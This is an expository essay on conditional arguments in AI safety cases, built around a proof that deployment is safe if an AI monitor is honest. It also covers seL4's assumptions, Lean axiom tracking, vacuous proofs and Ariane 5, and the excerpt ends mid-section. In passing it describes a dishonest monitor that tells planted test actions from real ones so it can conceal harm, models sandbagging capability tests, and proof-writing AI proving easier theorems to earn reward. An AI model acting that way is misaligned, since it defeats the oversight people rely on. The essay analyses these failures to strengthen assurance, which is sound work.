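# Conditional safety arguments in AI assurance cases: what they prove and how their assumptions are discharged

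## What a conditional safety claim establishes

A safety case, which some engineers call an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence have long written them, and around 2024 AI developers and governments began to take an interest in them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Safety cases often contain conditional arguments, which show that a system is safe if some assumption holds. An example is "If the monitor is honest, deployment is safe", where the monitor is a second system that reads an AI system's actions or reasoning and reports what looks harmful. A proof of this conditional could be correct even if all of the monitor's reports were false, because it shows only that deployment would be safe if the monitor were honest.

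According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to assess a system's safety as a whole. Safety cases grew out of this dissatisfaction. They treat a system as unsafe until its developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Critics of the method say that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the exercise creates false assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

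*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a safety case as a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The claim that the whole case is meant to support is called the top claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues add a scope, which describes the system and its deployment and states the assumptions under which the case holds. In their sketch of a case for an imaginary model, an AI assistant watches users' activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The sketch argues that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, so the argument doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty. For a model that does have that ability, a developer may have to argue from safeguards, and then the assistant's honesty matters a great deal.

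### The monitor argument line by line

A conditional argument relies mainly on two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives B from A and "if A, then B", where A is the antecedent and B the consequent. Conditional proof establishes "if A, then B" by assuming A, deriving B with its help, and then withdrawing the assumption. The proof never asserts A and is valid even when A is false.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A computer can check validity, given a formal version of the argument. Soundness depends on the world. (In the extreme case the assumptions can never hold together, and the proof is vacuous: correct, and uninformative about any real system.)

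A proof layout from the logic textbooks of Patrick Suppes and E. J. Lemmon helps show what the monitor conditional rests on. The left-hand column lists the numbers of the assumptions each line rests on. An assumption rests on itself. A line that follows from earlier lines has all their numbers in its list, and conditional proof removes one number from the list.

| Rests on | Line | Statement | Reason |
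|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | The monitor is honest. | Assumption |
| 2 | (2) | If the monitor is honest, it reports every harmful action it sees. | Assumption |
| 3 | (3) | The monitor sees every harmful action. | Assumption |
| 4 | (4) | Staff stop every action that the monitor reports, in time. | Assumption |
| 1, 2 | (5) | The monitor reports every harmful action it sees. | 1, 2, modus ponens |
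| 1, 2, 3 | (6) | The monitor reports every harmful action. | 3, 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | (7) | Staff stop every harmful action in time: deployment is safe. | 4, 6 |
| 2, 3, 4 | (8) | If the monitor is honest, deployment is safe. | 1, 7, conditional proof |

Lines 6 and 7 abbreviate an argument about an arbitrary harmful action. The monitor sees the action, by (3), and so reports it, by (5), and staff stop it in time, by (4). The argument assumes only that the action is harmful, so it applies to every harmful action. "Safe" here means only what line 7 states, and a real case would have to defend that definition. Theft of the model's weights, for instance, is a harm that staff cannot prevent by stopping the model's own actions.

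The left column of line 8 no longer lists assumption 1, but it still lists 2, 3 and 4. The derivation therefore proves "if the monitor is honest, deployment is safe" only under those three assumptions, and each of them can fail even when the monitor is honest. The monitor might mistake a destructive command for routine maintenance and not report it, contrary to (2). It might read one log while the AI system acts through a channel that the log doesn't record, contrary to (3). Or its report might arrive at 3 a.m. in an inbox that nobody checks until 9, contrary to (4).

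Three more uses of conditional proof would withdraw those assumptions too, leaving one long sentence: if an honest monitor reports every harmful action it sees, the monitor sees every harmful action, and staff stop every reported action in time, then if the monitor is honest, deployment is safe. The left column, which lists the remaining assumptions, would then be empty. But the sentence would be a truth of logic. It would hold equally for a closely guarded laboratory model and a system whose monitor broke last week, so an empty left column doesn't show that anyone has examined the system.

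If a harmful action does get through, line 7 is false, so at least one of the four assumptions is false (modus tollens). Investigators cannot infer which one from the incident alone. Two similar-looking inferences are invalid. A year without harm does not show that the monitor is honest, since the AI system may have attempted nothing harmful. Catching the monitor in a lie also does not show that deployment is unsafe, since something else may be preventing harm. This second error is common and is called denying the antecedent.

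### Two meanings of "discharge"

Logicians and safety engineers both speak of discharging an assumption, but they mean different things. A logician discharges the honesty assumption at line 8 by moving it out of the left column and into the "if" of the conclusion. This takes one line and requires no knowledge of the monitor. An engineer discharges the same assumption by showing, with tests or a further proof, that the monitor is honest. Modus ponens on line 8 then gives "deployment is safe", which still depends on the assumptions about reporting, seeing and stopping.

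Confusing the two senses of "discharge" matters because the logician's kind leaves the monitor's honesty as uncertain as it was before. A reader told that "we have discharged every assumption" should therefore ask which sense the writer means, since moving every assumption into an "if" clause of the conclusion would satisfy the logician. From here on, "discharge" has the engineer's sense, and an open assumption is one that the conclusion depends on and that nobody has discharged.

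The engineer's discharge is rarely final either. Suppose staff plant a thousand harmless actions that look harmful in the stream, and the monitor reports every one. This is decent evidence of honesty, but it replaces the 1 in the left column with a new assumption, roughly that the monitor treats real actions as it treated the planted ones. The replacement helps if the new assumption is easier to check or believe than the old one. The monitor might be able to recognise planted actions, and assurance engineers call this possibility a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

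Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute listed sandbagging among their unsolved questions, along with how far anyone can rely on capability tests. They concluded that they could not yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier systems. The gap they described is in arguments and evidence, not in conditional proof, which has been routine since the 1930s.

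### Two hypotheses from autumn 2026

Mathematicians have long relied on unproven assumptions. In the autumn of 2026, two of the most heavily used were settled within a month of each other, one proved and the other disproved.

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Generations of mathematicians have proved theorems that assume it is true. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that the hypothesis implies a tight limit on the error in $\mathrm{li}(x)$, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a number $x$. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld made the limit explicit by showing that, if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x/8\pi$ for every $x$ from 2,657 up. Both proofs were complete, but they did not establish that the limit holds, because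 the hypothesis itself had not been proved.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Von Koch's and Schoenfeld's theorems, which assumed the hypothesis, now hold unconditionally by modus ponens, without any change to their proofs. Conditional theorems are convenient because different people can prove the conditional and its antecedent separately, even a century apart.

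The two pieces do have to fit together. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on four grounds. First, experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Second, dozens of people had compiled the code. Third, several independent programs had checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Fourth, and most relevant to safety cases, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library is exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. The equivalent check on the monitor argument would determine whether "honest" in line 2 means the same thing as what the test with planted actions measured. Safety engineers have no tool that compares the two automatically.

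Conditional proof also helped readers navigate the Riemann proof. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), separates one hard estimate about prime numbers from the analysis that derives the hypothesis from it. Its compilers had the analysis machine-checked on its own, with the estimate as an explicit assumption, so readers could be certain that the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis before reading the argument for the estimate. Two independent checkers also accepted the complete proof. Without that, the certified result would still have depended on an open assumption.

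By contrast, the other hypothesis, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. ETH, from 1999, is the hypothesis that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. A stronger version, SETH, concerns longer clauses and has a constant close to 1. In late October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent of order $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. This exponent divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for every $c > 0$, which contradicts ETH. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes ETH separately, also with a formal proof in Lean, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) gave a simpler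 refutation a month later.

The refutation of ETH also refuted SETH the same day, with no further work. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, this follows because SETH implies ETH. The inference is modus tollens again. A conditional is still useful when its consequent turns out to be false, because it then shows that its antecedent is false too.

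The proofs of the many theorems that assumed ETH or SETH are as correct as before. One such theorem says that if ETH is true, no algorithm for finding a clique of $k$ points among $n$ in a network, meaning a group of points that all connect to one another, can do fundamentally better than the obvious method, which takes time of order $n^k$. Another says that if SETH is true, comparing every pair is close to the best possible way to find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection. Both conditional statements still hold, but they no longer give any reason to believe these limits. The limits may still be true, as Fortnow notes of such consequences in general, but they would need support on other grounds.

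A few consequents did turn out to be false, but showing this took a separate argument. ETH implied that finding the largest clique among $n$ points takes exponential time in $n$. The clique problem can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem with only a fixed multiple of $n$ variables, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT also gives a fast algorithm for the clique problem. The old limit is therefore false, but proving that required this second conditional, from 3-SAT to cliques. For the travelling salesman problem, the same rewriting uses too many variables, and the best known algorithm is as slow as it was in September.

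The same is true of the monitor argument. If investigators catch the monitor lying, line 8 still holds and the derivation contains no mistake, but the safety case has lost its support. Whether deployment is unsafe then depends on what else restrains the AI system. The practical consequences of losing an assumption can be slight or severe. A lying monitor would be a more pressing problem than the claimed refutation of ETH, which has had no practical consequences so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated a day after the announcement that OpenAI's algorithm only performs exhaustive search until the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

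In 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained that the press had reported it as impossible to improve on the standard method for computing edit distance, the number of single-letter changes that separate two strings. The result assumed SETH, but the press had left that condition out. In reply, Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) granted that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions. He thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon, however, and had some sympathy for science writers who omit them. This was a reasonable bet, and it held for ten years. After that, anyone who remembered only "impossible" had an unsupported belief and no way of noticing. A board of directors runs the same risk if a conditional safety case is reported to it only as "deployment is safe".

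### Proof by cases

An argument can sometimes drop an assumption without showing whether it is true. If the system is safe when assumption A is true, and also safe when A is false, then the system is safe, because A is either true or false. Logicians call this proof by cases.

In a well-known example from number theory, Gauss conjectured that the class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails in certain number systems, eventually grows past any limit. Erich Hecke showed that this follows if a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis is true. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn showed that it also follows if the generalised hypothesis is false. Together, these results established Gauss's conjecture 92 years before Alpöge's proof.

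For the monitor, the missing half is an argument that deployment is safe even if the monitor is dishonest. The planted actions can supply that argument if staff keep planting them throughout the deployment and "dishonest" means "not honest". The derivation can then continue from line 8.

| Rests on | Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (9) | If the monitor is dishonest, it fails to report a planted action before it fails to report a real one. | Assumption |
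| 10 | (10) | Staff halt the deployment at the first planted action that the monitor fails to report, before any further action takes effect. | Assumption |
| 4, 9, 10 | (11) | If the monitor is dishonest, deployment is safe. | 4, 9, 10 |
| none | (12) | The monitor is honest or dishonest. | Logic |
| 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 | (13) | Deployment is safe. | 8, 11, 12, proof by cases |

Line 11 holds because, if the monitor is dishonest, every real harmful action before the halt was reported and staff stopped it, and nothing takes effect after the halt. Line 13, the top claim, does not have the number 1 beside it, so it requires no evidence that the monitor is honest.

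The conclusion still depends on the other numbered assumptions. Line 9 is a strong assumption, because a monitor that can tell planted actions from real ones could report every planted action and conceal any real ones it chose. Both halves of the argument also depend on (4), so the assurance case fails if a single night shift ignores the monitor's reports, whether or not the monitor is honest. A developer gains most from a proof by cases when the argument for a dishonest monitor relies on quite different safeguards from the argument for an honest one, such as a person who must approve every consequential action and never sees the monitor's reports.

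### How much doubt the conclusion inherits

Evidence about a monitor will not make its honesty certain, so the practical question is how much confidence survives the trip from the premises to the conclusion. Write A for "the monitor is honest". The situations in which A holds and the system is safe are some of the situations in which the system is safe, which gives

$$P(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; P(A) \times P(\text{safe given } A).$$

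If, for illustration, the monitor has a 0.9 probability of being honest and the system has a 0.99 probability of being safe when the monitor is honest, the probability of both is 0.891. The overall probability of safety then ranges from 0.891, if the system is never safe with a dishonest monitor, to 0.991, if it always is. A proof by cases narrows this range by also addressing the dishonest case. If the developer shows that the system has a 0.95 probability of being safe with a dishonest monitor, the overall probability is 0.986, and it would not fall below 0.95 however unlikely the monitor was to be honest.

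High confidence in the conditional alone gives little assurance that deployment is safe. In a derivation like the one above, "if the monitor is honest, deployment is safe" is false only when the monitor is honest and deployment is unsafe. On the same figures, that has a probability of 0.009, so the conditional is 99.1 percent likely to be true. If the probability of honesty drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability of safety given honesty stays at 0.99, the conditional becomes 99.9 percent likely to be true, but the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 0.099. A developer who reported only confidence in the conditional would therefore report a higher number for a less trustworthy monitor.

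The doubt in a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in its premises. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false.

| Premise | Doubt (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| (1) The monitor is honest | 10 percent |
| (2) If honest, it reports every harmful action it sees | 1 percent |
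| (3) It sees every harmful action | 5 percent |
| (4) Staff stop every reported action in time | 2 percent |
| Most doubt the conclusion can inherit | 18 percent |

The conclusion that deployment is safe is then at least 82 percent likely. Line 8, the conditional, rests only on the last three premises and so is at least 92 percent likely. The rule does not require the premises to fail independently, and they may not, since a badly run company could easily have both a poor monitor and an inattentive night shift. If the failures were independent, the chance that all four premises hold would be about 83 percent, slightly above the guaranteed minimum.

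Under this rule, an argument with many premises guarantees little. If twenty premises are each 95 percent likely to be true, their doubts add up to 100 percent and the argument guarantees nothing. Strict targets are hard to reach for the same reason. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch for frontier AI, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. To meet that target from the four premises alone, a developer would need their doubts to total less than one in ten million. For comparison, a monitor that catches all of a thousand planted actions could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence, miss three in every thousand. A false premise need not lead to a catastrophe, so the developer could get closer to the target by arguing separately about how bad a failure of the monitor would be.

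## The seL4 kernel: a machine-checked proof and its list of assumptions

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware directly, so every other program on the machine depends on it. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that need such control. In 2009, a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a machine-checked proof of seL4, which then had 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, the language that spells out individual processor instructions. The team published the proof's assumptions along with its result, and the project still maintains the list, so readers can follow what became of each assumption.

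The proof shows that the C code does what its specification says. The specification formally describes what each kernel operation should do, with little about how. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) describes the team's use of the programming language Haskell for an executable specification that sits between this specification and the C code. The proof uses a technique called refinement, which pairs states of the C program with states of the specification. It shows that whenever the code takes a step from a paired state, the specification allows a step from the matching state, and the two resulting states are also paired. So if the kernel starts in a paired state, it stays in one after any number of steps, and the specification allows everything the code does. The proof assumed that separate code, run at boot, would put the kernel into such a state.

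Code that meets such a specification cannot contain several common kinds of bug, including buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences, memory leaks and undefined behaviour, according to the seL4 project. The project also warns that users may expect things of the kernel that none of the proved properties cover. If the specification allows unwanted behaviour, the code may behave that way and the proof will still be correct.

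The proof took a lot of work. The *Experience Report* gives its length as more than 150,000 lines of proof script. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, a summary of the team's main paper, gives about 200,000, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. The team wrote the script for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, or program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lin puts the work specific to seL4 at about 11 person-years. The total was about 20, including the tools and libraries that the team had to build first.

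The opening slide of the talk presenting *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) read "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to the words "conditions apply". The conditions were that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware all worked correctly.

### What became of each assumption

The project's current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, is longer than the 2009 summary and more exact.

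| Assumption | State today | Who has to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | Discharged on some processor types | Whoever builds the kernel, by using a supported processor and the right settings |
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | Open; reviewed by hand | seL4's developers |
| The code manages the processor's caches correctly | Open; reviewed by hand | seL4's developers |
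| The boot code (about 1,200 lines) leaves the kernel in a consistent starting state | Open; reviewed by hand | seL4's developers |
| Memory behaves normally while the kernel runs | Mostly discharged, with a gap that rests on human judgement | seL4's developers |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Open | Whoever builds the whole system |
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | Open, and beyond the reach of proof | Chip makers and operators |
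| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | False; the project limits its claim instead | Nobody |

The compiler is the clearest success. The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, which a compiler must turn into a binary before a processor can run it. A compiler bug could have made that binary do anything. The project closed this gap with an automatic tool that proves the compiled binary matches the C code, so the compiler can have bugs as long as they don't affect this binary. According to an older seL4 page, the method was restricted to moderate levels of optimisation, the rewriting by which compilers make code faster. According to the current page, it requires only the correct compiler settings.

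Discharging the assumption introduced new, smaller ones, as testing the monitor with planted actions did. The tool relies partly on Z3 and SONOLAR, automatic solvers that the project trusts less than Isabelle/HOL. The discharge also covers only some builds, so anyone who compiles seL4 for an unsupported processor, or changes a setting, must make the old assumption again. More generally, the project has not proved every property for every platform, and builders must check whether their configuration is on the project's list of verified ones.

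The team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but only down to an executable specification, and the present code still relies on manual review. The team thinks the remaining low-level assumptions could all be discharged in principle, since other research groups have verified assembly code and hardware management of this kind. Combining those methods with the existing proof in one framework is still a scientific problem.

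Virtual memory gives each program its own view of memory. The kernel uses it to keep programs apart, and the team fully verified that part. But virtual memory can also affect how the kernel reads and writes its own data. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the team justified this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour. Isabelle/HOL checked the proof of each condition but could not check that the set was complete. On this point, the team tells readers of the page, "you have to trust us".

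The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) is the one users are most likely to overlook. Disk controllers and network cards often write to memory without going through the processor. The kernel's protections work on the processor, so a faulty or malicious device could overwrite the kernel itself. seL4 cannot prevent this on its own. Some machines have an IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory each device can reach. On a machine without one, the system's builder must either leave out such devices or trust both them and their drivers, the programs that operate them. The seL4 project says those drivers must also be formally verified for the proof to carry over. Only the builder, who chooses the devices, can discharge this assumption.

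A later proof, of confidentiality, shows that secrets do not leak from one program to another. It assumes that the formal model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can flow, but the seL4 page states, "We know this not to be the case." One program may learn another's secret from how long an operation takes, and the model does not include timing. In the terms of the monitor argument, the proof is valid, but the argument for "no secret ever leaks" is unsound. The project therefore narrowed its top claim to say that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model, which include all storage inside the kernel and exclude timing. The false assumption does not undermine this narrower claim, provided that readers do not mistake it for the original one.

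An older list from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, assumed hardware "working according to specification", while the current list assumes hardware working as the formal model predicts. The new wording is stricter and closer to what the proof needs, since a chip can meet its maker's specification and still do things that the model leaves out. No proof can discharge this assumption completely, because theorems about the code don't cover physical events such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory.

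The project also assumes that higher-order logic, the logic of the proof, is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked the proof correctly. It leaves these two assumptions off the main list because they are of a different kind, and advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the main list first. This seems right, because someone could easily buy an unsuitable network card, whereas a flaw in the logic would affect all of mathematics.

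### How proof software tracks assumptions

seL4's developers did not have to remember every function they had left unproved. As a discussion on the project's forum, *Which code is verified?*, explains, people list the kernel's entry points once, by hand. The prover then requires either a proof or an explicit assumption for every C function that those entry points call, directly or through other functions. If one has neither, the whole proof fails. The functions with assumptions turn out to be the ones that touch the hardware and the ones that run only at boot.

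This catches assumptions about functions but cannot catch the one about DMA, because no C function corresponds to a network card writing to memory on its own. The assumption comes from the formal model of the machine, which does not include such writes, and a person had to notice it and write it down.

Lean, the proof language of the Riemann proof, has a general tool for the same job. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the author asserts without proof. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. Three standard axioms of Lean's logic appear in most such lists and cause no concern, but any other axiom is worth questioning. For example, a proof that relies on Lean's compiler to carry out a calculation has an extra axiom for that calculation.

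The command also reveals unfinished proofs. An author who cannot yet prove a step can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean accepts the proof with a warning. Any other theorem that relies on that proof compiles without a warning, and only its list of axioms, which includes `sorryAx`, shows that it is incomplete.

The command has an important limit, which a short piece of Lean about the monitor makes visible.

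```lean
opaque Honest : Prop
opaque Safe : Prop

axiom honest : Honest
axiom link : Honest → Safe

theorem safe1 : Safe := link honest
theorem safe2 (h : Honest) (k : Honest → Safe) : Safe := k h
```

The first two lines introduce the statements "the monitor is honest" and "deployment is safe" without settling whether either is true. Both theorems derive safety from honesty by the same modus ponens. For `safe1`, the command lists `honest` and `link`. For `safe2`, it reports no axioms, because the same two assumptions are now hypotheses, written in brackets in the theorem's statement. This empty list corresponds to the empty left column in the monitor argument. `safe2` proves only that if the monitor is honest, and honesty brings safety, then deployment is safe. Somebody who reads the theorem's name and the empty list but skips the brackets will think Lean has proved far more than it has.

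Definitions can mislead in the same way. If an author defines "safe" as a statement that is always true, Lean will accept a proof that the system is safe and will list nothing suspicious. In a review of one Lean project, the Ethereum Foundation describes a rarer risk. Lean's elaborator translates what people write into the simpler language read by Lean's core checker, the kernel. A bug in the elaborator could not make the kernel accept a falsehood, but the kernel could accept a valid proof of a different statement from the one the author meant.

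*Verification Overview* is an automatically generated report on a RISC-V interpreter written in Lean (RISC-V is an open processor design). It lists 113 theorems as proved, all without added axioms, and one with a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It also sorts the theorems by what they prove, with none under soundness and 38 unclassified. These counts help track progress, but a prospective user still has to read the theorems to learn whether any covers the intended use.

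The same problem arises with AI systems that write proofs, since a system rewarded for finished proofs can earn its reward by proving something easier than what people asked for. The software company Axiom restricts its proof-writing agent with Lean's comparator, which checks that the finished proof proves the theorem people approved. People still have to review that theorem.

### Vacuous proofs

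A theorem can also state all its hypotheses explicitly and still be worthless if no system could satisfy them together. Suppose an engineer wants to prove something about a monitor that takes $t$ milliseconds to check an action. The hardware model gives $t \ge 5$. The requirements document gives $t < 3$, which should have been proved, but somebody copies it in as an assumption. No value of $t$ satisfies both, so the engineer can now prove any claim about the monitor.

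1. The check takes at least 5 milliseconds. (Assumption)
2. The check takes less than 3 milliseconds. (Assumption)
3. Either the check takes at least 5 milliseconds, or deployment is safe. (From 1, since an "or" statement is true when one side is)
4. The check does not take at least 5 milliseconds. (From 2)
5. Deployment is safe. (From 3 and 4)

Every step is valid, so Lean would accept the proof. It doesn't depend on what "deployment is safe" means, so five similar lines would prove that deployment is unsafe. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, meaning that anything follows from a contradiction. The mistake is easy to see when the two assumptions are side by side, but in a real project they might be in different files, thousands of lines apart, and conflict only in combination with a third. `#print axioms` does not reveal the conflict, because it leaves out hypotheses and lists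 axioms without checking whether they are consistent.

The standard way to check that assumptions are consistent is to give a case that satisfies all of them at once. If the hardware model had given $t \ge 1$, then both assumptions would be true when $t = 2$. Valid steps from true statements never lead to a contradiction, so the assumptions would be consistent. In a larger proof, the case may be a complete state of the machine or a complete run of a program, and the proof assistant can confirm that it meets every assumption.

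The case that satisfies the assumptions should also be realistic. If only monitors that never receive an action to check can satisfy them, the assumptions are consistent, but the theorem is still nearly empty. Even a realistic case shows only that some possible system meets the assumptions, not that the deployed one does. Engineers sometimes add a second check by breaking the program on purpose and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it did not depend on the part they broke.

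### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, and the work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that they came to 180 million lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort.

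The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything crashes. For each library, OSS-Fuzz has small test programs that pass an input to some of the library's functions. Fuzzing can only try some inputs, so the researchers turned the tests into statements about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that a compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The core of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs. Claude first patched the bugs that made the statement false for some libraries.

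These are strong results, and Anthropic stated their bounds. The theorems concern 239 entry points, each in a single-threaded program with all its code in one file, running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. People mean many different things by "formally verified", as Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out, and here the phrase means this. Someone who uses one of the libraries in a deployed program, and wants to conclude that the program is safe, has to add several premises:

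1. The deployed program contains the code that the proof is about. Often it does not, since Anthropic itself notes that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", which are different processor designs, and combine them with a different standard C library. The user also needs the patched version wherever the proof required a patch.
2. The program calls the library as the test program does, with the same functions in a compatible order and in a single thread.
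3. Inputs stay under 64 MB, and the program has the memory that the proof allows for.
4. The real processor and the real Linux behave as the models do.
5. The rest of the program is safe too, and a normal exit is enough for safety. A library that misreads a dosage and then exits normally satisfies the theorem.

The theorems support none of these premises. The user can discharge the third with a line of code that rejects large inputs. Discharging the second requires reading the test program, and discharging the fifth may take more work than everything else combined.

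A separate project, begun in mid-September, bears on the first premise. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about an x86 program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux. This is much harder than proving something about a program that uses musl, the simpler C library in Anthropic's proofs. On the processor the team chose, the routine that a glibc program uses to compare two pieces of text at startup has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. The equivalent routine in musl has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The new proof assumes, among other things, that the processor matches the one in the team's development machine, that requests to Linux for memory never fail, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It therefore closes one gap for people whose machines meet its assumptions.

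The check against vacuity is also useful for the theorem in Leip's post. Under that theorem, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but runs may crash or get stuck during start-up. A program that never got past start-up could therefore satisfy this part of the theorem without doing anything useful. Showing one run that meets all the assumptions and reaches the main function rules this out.

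Now that AI systems write the proofs, most of the human work lies in the assumptions. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but Lean checks them, so nobody needs to read them. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and any error in those lines carries over into the conclusion. By DeepMind's figures, this trusted part is 250 times smaller than the proof but still three times as long as seL4's C code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

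Ordinary testing can help discharge the remaining assumptions. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers had already proved that it handles every input correctly, assuming that the real compiler and memory behave as the model does. They tested that assumption by fuzzing the program with about 64 million altered inputs, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. This is fair evidence for the assumption, though only for the compiler and machine in the test.

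*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a similar experiment, in which a programmer fuzzed a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been verified in Lean. The verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), but the programmer found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One, in a part that had no specification, let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that every proof about such a program assumes to be correct.

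## The Ariane 5 failure and the standards for handing on assumptions

Anyone who builds on seL4 can look up what its proof assumes, but the engineers who reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket in its successor, Ariane 5, had no comparable list. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 took off from Kourou in French Guiana, flew normally for about half a minute, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. Press reports put the loss at half a billion dollars.

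The calculation that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5. It ran in the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement so that the main computer could steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. It included a task that aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let staff resume a countdown after a late hold without repeating the full alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the project kept the feature so that the two rockets would share their software.

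### The argument for leaving out a protection

The alignment task calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer. A 16-bit integer can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, and converting a number outside that range causes an error. Programmers can protect a conversion with code that handles the error, but this takes processor time, and the team wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they judged that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

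For the horizontal bias, their argument was:

1. If the horizontal bias stays within the 16-bit range while the alignment task runs, the conversion never fails.
2. On this rocket, the horizontal bias stays within that range.
3. So the conversion never fails, and it needs no protection.

Line 1 is true of every rocket, but line 2 depends on the trajectory, and it was true of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at first and built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so its horizontal bias exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. This made the antecedent of line 1 false, though the conditional itself was still true.

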